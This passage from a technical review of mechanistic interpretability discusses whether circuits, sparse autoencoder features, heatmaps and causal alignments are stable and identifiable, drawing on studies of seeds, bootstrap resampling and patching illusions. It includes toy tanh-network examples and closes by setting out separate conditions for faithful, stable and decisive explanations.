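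Mahale proposes that anyone who files such an explanation should also report what share of defensible analyses supports it. The results come from one model and one task. A replication on a Pythia model was planned but had not been run at the time of publication.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

A circuit depends on the inputs and settings used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll, and measures its variance.

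They began with single connections in GPT-2 small. For each input, they patched one connection and recorded the change in output. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of this effect across inputs was about half its mean. A connection can matter more for one sentence than for another, so this variation is not an error, but it makes an average over a small sample imprecise.

Exact patching is slow, so most large studies use an approximation called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. With this approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The search then keeps the connections with the highest scores, so a small error can change whether a connection is included in the circuit.

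Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on altered data for three tasks and three models to see the consequences for whole circuits. One alteration was the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the original with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.

| Change in the data | Average overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 56% |
| New data for the same task | 79% |
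| Paraphrased prompts | 80% |

Changing the settings had larger effects in some cases. In an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B, two variants of the same approximation gave circuits for indirect object identification that overlapped by only about 7 per cent. These circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. Their instability therefore suggests a problem with the search method rather than the existence of several faithful explanations.

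Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability from non-identifiability. More data or exact calculation would make the circuits converge if the cause is a small sample or a crude approximation, but no amount of data would single out one circuit if several fit equally well. Circuits vary from run to run in both cases, so the variation alone isn't enough to identify the cause. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80 per cent across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

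### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Some researchers look for explanations in directions of activation space instead of neurons or connections. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + b,

where most of the coefficients zᵢ are zero and none is negative. The dictionary vectors eᵢ are called features, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Some have hoped that the features would form a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

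If such a list exists and the method finds it, training the autoencoder again should give the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing the random seed while keeping the language model, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared.

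Later studies used a similar threshold but different definitions and smaller dictionaries, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% found in at least 95% of 95 other runs |
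| Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64% found in all three runs |

Paulo and Belrose found that many of the unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a single run misses some interpretable features. Even when they compared nine runs, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

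The language model's weights were fixed, so these differences come from the autoencoder, whose training can end at many different solutions. The autoencoder's design also affects how stable its features are. The autoencoders in the table keep a fixed number of active features for each token. When Lim and colleagues raised this number from 64 to 128 and then to 256, the share of stable features fell from 64 per cent to 56 and then to 3 per cent. At 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

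An older design, which penalises large coefficients instead of fixing the number of active features, is much more stable. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of its features were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent of other runs), compared with about 10 per cent of the newer design's. But at similar sparsity, the older design captured only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the newer one. Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer one dictionary, since a method can become more repeatable by capturing less of that variation.

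### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders to find out what distinguishes the features that fail to reappear. These features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on the language model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable features.

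Taken together, however, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. For example, in a plane, one autoencoder might learn three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any vector in the plane with non-negative coefficients. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature in one set counts as a match for any feature in the other.

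A test on artificial data supported this account. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The test shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but not that shared subspaces cause all the instability in language models. Where a shared subspace is the cause, researchers can make stable claims about the subspace a model uses, but not about individual directions within it.

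More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, where most features did not reappear. Automatically generated descriptions of those features could still score well, so a high-scoring description is not evidence that a feature is reproducible.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could identify stable features from a single run. They calculated six statistics for each feature, such as how often it was active and how close its nearest neighbours in the dictionary were. A simple classifier using these statistics ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when using only how often each feature was active.

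Lim and colleagues found that the closeness of a feature's neighbours was the best single predictor of whether it would reappear. Contrary to their expectation, features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. A crowded feature might seem stable only because some neighbour is close enough to count as a match, so they also compared when the matched features were active. They found a typical correlation of 0.90, against 0.03 or less for the next-best match.

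Dictionary size also changes the features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs as dictionaries grew, and note that several specific features in a larger dictionary may replace one general feature in a smaller one. A specific feature can also keep a general one from activating on some inputs. If the dictionary has a feature for the word "lion", the feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on that word. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "lion". Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the units the model uses.

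### Heatmaps from different image networks

Researchers can also repeat an explanation method on networks with different weights and compare the results. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied whether heatmaps could reveal which parts of a picture people rely on when they judge its authenticity. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. They trained six image networks with different architectures to predict how authentic people found AI-generated pictures.

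The researchers trained each architecture ten times, with different random seeds and different divisions of the data. One type of heatmap, Grad-CAM, uses gradients to weight the patterns that a network's last convolutional layer detects. These heatmaps agreed well across training runs of the same architecture, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, but agreed much less across different architectures.

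Re Depaolini and Hasson found high agreement within architectures, but they kept the main body of each network frozen and retrained only a small readout at the end. All ten versions therefore used the same internal features, so the agreement doesn't show how stable the heatmaps would be if someone retrained the whole network.

Two other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. The first hides small squares, and its heatmaps had correlations near zero between most architectures. This method was too slow to repeat within each architecture, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the method. The second, LIME, hides irregular patches and fits a simple model to the results. Its heatmaps had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 within architectures but low ones between them, which is better evidence that the architectures themselves differ.

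The networks also made different predictions. Ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84 in this data set. Two of the six networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through quality, and had essentially no predictive power once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed quality's contribution. The other four retained a little. Because the networks compute different functions, two conflicting heatmaps may both be faithful. The conflict matters for anyone using the heatmaps to learn about people, because a network can predict human ratings well and still rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

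## Does a faithful explanation need identifiable weights?

Networks that compute different functions can each have a faithful explanation of their own. Networks that compute the same function with different weights are a harder case. If an explanation fits only one of them, a sceptic can argue that it doesn't explain their shared behaviour at all:

1. Many settings of the weights compute this network's function.
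2. Some of these settings have a property P, and others lack it.
3. The network's behaviour would therefore have been the same without P.
4. Only something that the behaviour depends on can explain it.
5. So a reading of these weights that cites P does not explain the behaviour.

Theorems and measurements support the first two steps for many networks, and the third follows because all members of a fibre give the same outputs. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which is a claim about explanation rather than networks, and it fails in ordinary cases. For example, a commuter who took the bus might have arrived at the same minute by train. The arrival time didn't depend on the bus, but the bus still explains how the commuter got there.

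The argument conflates two questions. The first is why a function gives a certain output for a certain input, and a good answer should hold for every network that computes the function. The second is how a particular network computes that output, and the answer can include properties that other networks computing the same function lack.

### Do recoverable weights guarantee interpretable features?

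If non-unique weights spoil an explanation, unique weights might guarantee one. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 paper that recoverable parameters guarantee that the user can interpret a network's features, but in the main text they say only that uniqueness makes an interpretation more meaningful.

A tanh network with one hidden layer and random weights is a counterexample to the stronger claim. It is irreducible with probability one, so by Sussmann's theorem its function determines its neurons up to order and sign. But the network is untrained, and the theorem doesn't imply that its neurons have a meaning a person could name.

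Several explanations can also remain possible when the weights are unique. The network tanh(2x) + tanh(3x) outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1.96 at x = 1. If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes", its answers are "no" and "yes". Sussmann's theorem applies here too, so the function determines the weights. Yet each neuron alone gives 0 at x = 0, and at x = 1 the first gives 0.96 and the second almost 1, so a circuit through either neuron reproduces both answers.

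A faithful explanation doesn't need unique weights either. A network with two hidden neurons can compute 3·tanh(2x + 1) with many different sets of weights. But every such network has a neuron whose activation changes fastest at x = −1/2, and the output is three times that activation, up to sign.

If a network's weights are identifiable up to the standard symmetries, any claim about them that remains true under those symmetries also holds for every other network with the same architecture and function. An analyst can therefore apply the claim to such a network without seeing its weights.

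### An analyst who has the weights

The most serious objection to the sceptic is that an analyst usually has access to the network. The analyst can read its weights, overwrite its activations and measure the results, so other networks that compute the same function are irrelevant to how this one works. According to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), such experiments can establish both what information a representation encodes and what causal role it plays in the network's behaviour. Interventions matter because reading the weights may not be enough. *Causal Abstraction* describes a small trained network whose weights offer no insight into whether it implements the expected algorithm.

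This objection defeats step 4, but it doesn't show that every true statement about the weights is explanatory. Members of a fibre can differ in convention, in idle structure or in how they carry out the computation.

Two networks differ only in convention if a fixed translation turns the activations of one into those of the other, and every experiment on one into an experiment on the other with the same result. The simplest case is rescaling a ReLU neuron by two, so that an activation of 4 in one network has the same effect as an activation of 2 in the other. The entries of a query vector are also conventional. Zeroing the first entry has different effects in two equivalent attention heads, but zeroing it in one corresponds to removing some combination of entries in the other. The experiment is sound, but it would be a mistake to attribute its result to "the first entry" as if that entry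 were the same in every equivalent head.

Idle structure is different because the weights do contain it. For example, a strong connection between two neurons that are never active together plays no part in how the network computes any output. It could still matter to someone who plans to train the network further, since training may cause the two neurons to be active together.

Konda raises a related concern about safety arguments that use behavioural tests to support claims about a model's internal computation. By the invariance criterion, these tests can't detect idle structure, however long they run.

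The last kind of difference is a real fact about implementation. For example, the two squaring networks from the discussion of polynomial activations compute the same outputs from different first-layer activations. In one, the activations x₁² and x₂² are both 1 whether the input is (1, 1) or (1, −1). In the other, (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² are 4 and 0 for the first input and 0 and 4 for the second. No translation connects the two networks, because one first layer gives different activations for inputs that the other maps to the same activations. These activations occur in normal runs, so a full account of either network should mention them, even though the function doesn't determine which network is running.

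A better version of step 4 would therefore let an explanation of how a network computes cite anything that stays the same when the convention changes and takes part in the network's normal runs.

### Explaining only through invariants

A cautious analyst could accept the sceptic's argument and cite only invariants, such as the position of a bend or the product of a head's query and key matrices in a single attention layer. These invariants can't be accidents of one training run, and someone who sees only the outputs could in principle check claims about them.

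The drawback is that the explanation would leave out every fact about implementation. The analyst could no longer say whether the first layer of the squaring network distinguishes (1, 1) from (1, −1), or whether a network has a spare neuron that takes over when another fails. Anyone who wants to edit or monitor the network needs to know such things.

Which claims hold for every alternative also depends on which alternatives we include. A fibre contains only networks of one architecture. If we also include larger networks, "the network has one hidden neuron" no longer holds for all of them, because we can add two neurons that cancel each other without changing the function. If we include every program that computes the function, even a stored table of answers, only claims about the function itself hold for all of them. An explanation limited to those claims would only restate the behaviour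 that the analyst set out to explain.

A narrower remedy is to require only that an explanation stay the same under changes of convention, such as arbitrary choices of scale and coordinates. The explanation can then keep facts about the network's implementation, but the analyst must present them as claims about this network, not about the function it computes.

### Pragmatism, pluralism and patching illusions

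Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. They also describe a pluralist view, which accepts several explanations if they answer different questions or simplify the network in different ways.

Explanations can still conflict under pluralism. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They designed their enumeration to find such incompatible explanations.

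Pragmatism faces a different problem, because an intervention can control an output without revealing what normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this problem for subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction. Their toy example is a linear network that copies its input:

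h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first neuron carries x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, and the third produces the output. The table shows what happens if we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5.

| What we patch | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
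| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the average of h₁ and h₂ should rise from 0.5 to 2.5, so the patch adds 2 to both neurons. The network then gives the same output as it would for an input of 5. Ablating the same direction reduces the output to 0, so the direction looks both sufficient and necessary. But the patch works by using variation in a disconnected neuron to switch on a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They don't reject subspace patching, but they look for further evidence that a patched subspace is faithful. The last row is evidence that this one isn't, since replacing the full values of both neurons doesn't change the output.

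In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the developers of a leading method for finding such directions rejected the word "illusion". They regard these cases as discoveries about representations spread over several neurons. One of their arguments is that the copying network can be written in other coordinates:

output = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x.

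Described this way, the sum of h₁ and h₂ carries x to the output, and their difference cancels it. This also explains the last row of the table, because replacing both neurons changes the two terms equally. In a linear network the choice of coordinates is a convention, so no experiment can show that one description is right and the other wrong. The main experiments on the language model GPT-2, however, patched activations after a non-linear function had acted on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a status they lack in the toy network.

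Wu and colleagues also criticised the test for illusions. The test discards the part of a direction that the next layer ignores, and flags the direction if the remaining part has a much smaller effect. Both sides consider h₃ a good explanation, but its remaining part raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. The remaining part of the suspect direction (1, 1, 0) raises it to 2.6, so the test would count more strongly against h₃ than against the suspect direction.

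However, this criticism depends on whether the code rescales the remaining part to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does, and they expect this to make the problem worse. In the toy network, rescaling instead makes both directions give an output of 5, so the test flags neither. The example therefore doesn't settle how reliable the test is in a larger network.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2's neuron layers that encodes which of two names comes first. Patching the directions they found produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although the model was right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They reached about 70 per cent with the same method in the residual stream.

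Makelov and colleagues relied on a different measure, the fraction by which the gap between the two names' scores shrinks. Lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50 per cent reduction on this measure, even though the model's answer doesn't change. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and didn't show that it would work on any other pair.

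Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the International Conference on Learning Representations. That version still has "illusion" in its title. Neither side treats a successful patch as enough on its own.

### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a publishing rule based on this concern. Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A validation score measures what happened when researchers intervened. A causal claim also needs assumptions that explain why the result points to one mechanism and not another. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they claim a causal effect, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

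| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The output changes | The patch doesn't work through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own units |
| Causal abstraction | The alignment score is high | The search found a real correspondence |
| Probing with ablation | Removing a concept changes behaviour | The ablation removed all of the concept |

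Under the proposal, a paper's abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and on what basis. The main text would list the assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. A pragmatist who claims only to predict or control a network's behavior would be exempt.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show the need for this rule. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three partly did so. The two that separated them were both critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

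In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification. Under the stricter rule, only two of the seven papers on activation patching did so, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to the debate about illusions.

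These audits are weak evidence about the field. For the first audit, Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders in the second audit saw only abstracts and publication details, which rarely show what sections a paper contains. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu accept most of these limits and base their argument on the logic of causal claims, which holds regardless of the counts. But disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true, and other explanations may still compete with one that lists every assumption.

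### How flexible can an alignment be?

Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how the algorithm's variables are aligned with the network's activations, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out. The strictest alignments, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as constructive abstraction, match variables to sets of neurons. Looser alignments transform the activations before matching them to variables.

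Philosophers have met this problem in defining when a physical system performs a computation. On early accounts, it does so if some mapping connects its states to the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition is too weak, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask which mappings should count, and warn that permissive mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

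Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a version of the triviality result for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If any invertible transformation of each layer's activations is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
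- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, each input produces different activations, so the transformation can work like a lookup table that maps those activations to whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the transformation must produce activations that make the later layers give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition ensures that such activations exist.

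Sutter and colleagues aligned Pythia language models with an algorithm for indirect object identification. Flexible transformations reached 100 per cent accuracy under swaps even in models with random weights. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible transformation scored almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear transformations improved roughly in step with the model's own ability.

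Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear alignments reveal the real mechanism, but they say they can't justify it formally, and linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A firmer reason to suspect the flexible alignment is that it failed, as one would expect of a lookup table, when the training and test sets contained different names. An analyst who allows flexible alignments should therefore at least test them on cases unlike those used to fit them.

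Even with a fixed limit on alignments, ruling out rival explanations may take too much computation. Méloux and colleagues cite *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, for the conclusion that enumerating all the circuits in a complex model is intractable. Search methods therefore usually score one component at a time, which can miss circuits whose parts matter only in combination. This obstacle is separate from non-identifiability. Even if a network had only one valid explanation, an analyst who found it might be unable to check that no other exists.

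### What identifiable weights can explain

If a network's weights are identifiable, we can sometimes infer facts about its inner workings from its behaviour. A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. For example, a program that outlines objects in a picture should give mirrored outlines for a mirrored picture. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that if an equivariant network's weights are identifiable, every layer must also be equivariant.

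A small tanh network shows why:

f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(2x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ + 2x₂).

Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output. Swapping the weights attached to the inputs has the same effect, so it gives a second network with the same function. Because the weights are identifiable, the second network can differ from the original only in the order and signs of its neurons. Swapping the inputs must therefore rearrange the hidden neurons, and in this example it exchanges the two. In a deep network, the same reasoning gives a rearrangement for every hidden layer.

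The theorem holds for networks with inactive and duplicate neurons if the weights are identifiable once those neurons are removed. It covers tanh networks and some polynomial ones, but the general ReLU case is open and the theory doesn't include residual connections. It also proves only that each layer has some matching transformation, and doesn't determine which one training will produce.

Shahverdi and colleagues tested the idea on small image networks. They trained the networks with a penalty that encouraged left–right symmetry in the output but did not constrain individual layers. They measured how well a linear map could turn the first layer's activations for an image into those for its mirror image. In networks that reconstruct their input, the typical error was 3 per cent with tanh and 40 per cent with GELU. In classifiers, it was 8 per cent with tanh and 19 per cent with GELU.

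GELU's hidden symmetry explains the difference. Two opposite neurons can together pass a signal on unchanged, so the network can respect the mirror symmetry without rearranging its neurons. The GELU networks, especially those that reconstruct images, had learned many such pairs, so training favoured exceptional settings here. "Mirroring the picture rearranges these neurons" is therefore a good approximate explanation of the tanh networks but a poor one of the GELU networks.

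### Guarantees that don't need identifiable weights

Yan and colleagues proved guarantees for neuron labels that make no assumption about identifiable weights. Their method compares a neuron's activations with a list of k candidate concepts on n randomly drawn images and chooses the most similar concept. If similarity means the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen concept's true score falls short of the best candidate's by at most

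2·√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is 4.6 percentage points.

For stability, the method resamples the images many times, repeats the labelling and collects the most frequent labels. This bounds the probability that the set contains the right concept, but only if that concept is on the list and beats all the others by a fixed margin. If a neuron in a medical model responds to a hospital's markings on X-rays and "hospital marking" isn't on the list, the method will choose another label, and may choose the same one consistently across resamples.

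A high similarity score can also be uninformative. In one of the simulated cases, the neuron is active on 5 per cent of images and the concept appears in 0.1 per cent. The two agree on 95 per cent of images, mostly because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, yet the concept appears in fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activate the neuron.

Yan and colleagues call an explanation of a neuron "faithful" if it is similar to the neuron's activations, which doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output. The label "x" would perfectly match the activations of the copying network's first neuron, even though that neuron has no effect on the output.

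### Separate conditions for faithful, stable and decisive

An explanation of a known network is faithful if it correctly predicts the results of interventions within a stated range and the parts it names are used in normal runs. The second condition excludes idle connections and dormant neurons. Neither condition involves other networks, so a faithful explanation doesn't need identifiable weights.

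The answer is different for someone who sees only the network's outputs, because they can infer only the properties shared by all weights that produce those outputs. To make claims about individual neurons, they need a uniqueness theorem that covers the network, or at least a proof that the outputs determine the particular property in question.

Identifiability helps most when an analyst is checking whether a claim is stable under function-preserving changes to the weights. If the weights are identifiable, the analyst has to check only the standard symmetries. Otherwise, a hidden symmetry might make the claim false in an equivalent network. The claim about the squaring network's first layer is faithful but unstable under such changes, so an analyst shouldn't extend it to another network with the same outputs. Stability under changes in the analysis has to be tested empirically. No theorem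 about weights can settle it, because the weights stay fixed while the analyst's choices vary.

Tests can single out an explanation only from a stated class of rivals. The analyst has to limit how complex the alignment between an explanation and the network may be, choose interventions for which the rivals predict different results, and search the class well enough to trust the result. Identifiable weights rule out rivals that attribute the function to different weights, but they don't rule out other explanations of the same weights. For example, in tanh(2x) + tanh(3x), the two single-neuron circuits remain equally well supported until someone silences the neurons separately and then together.
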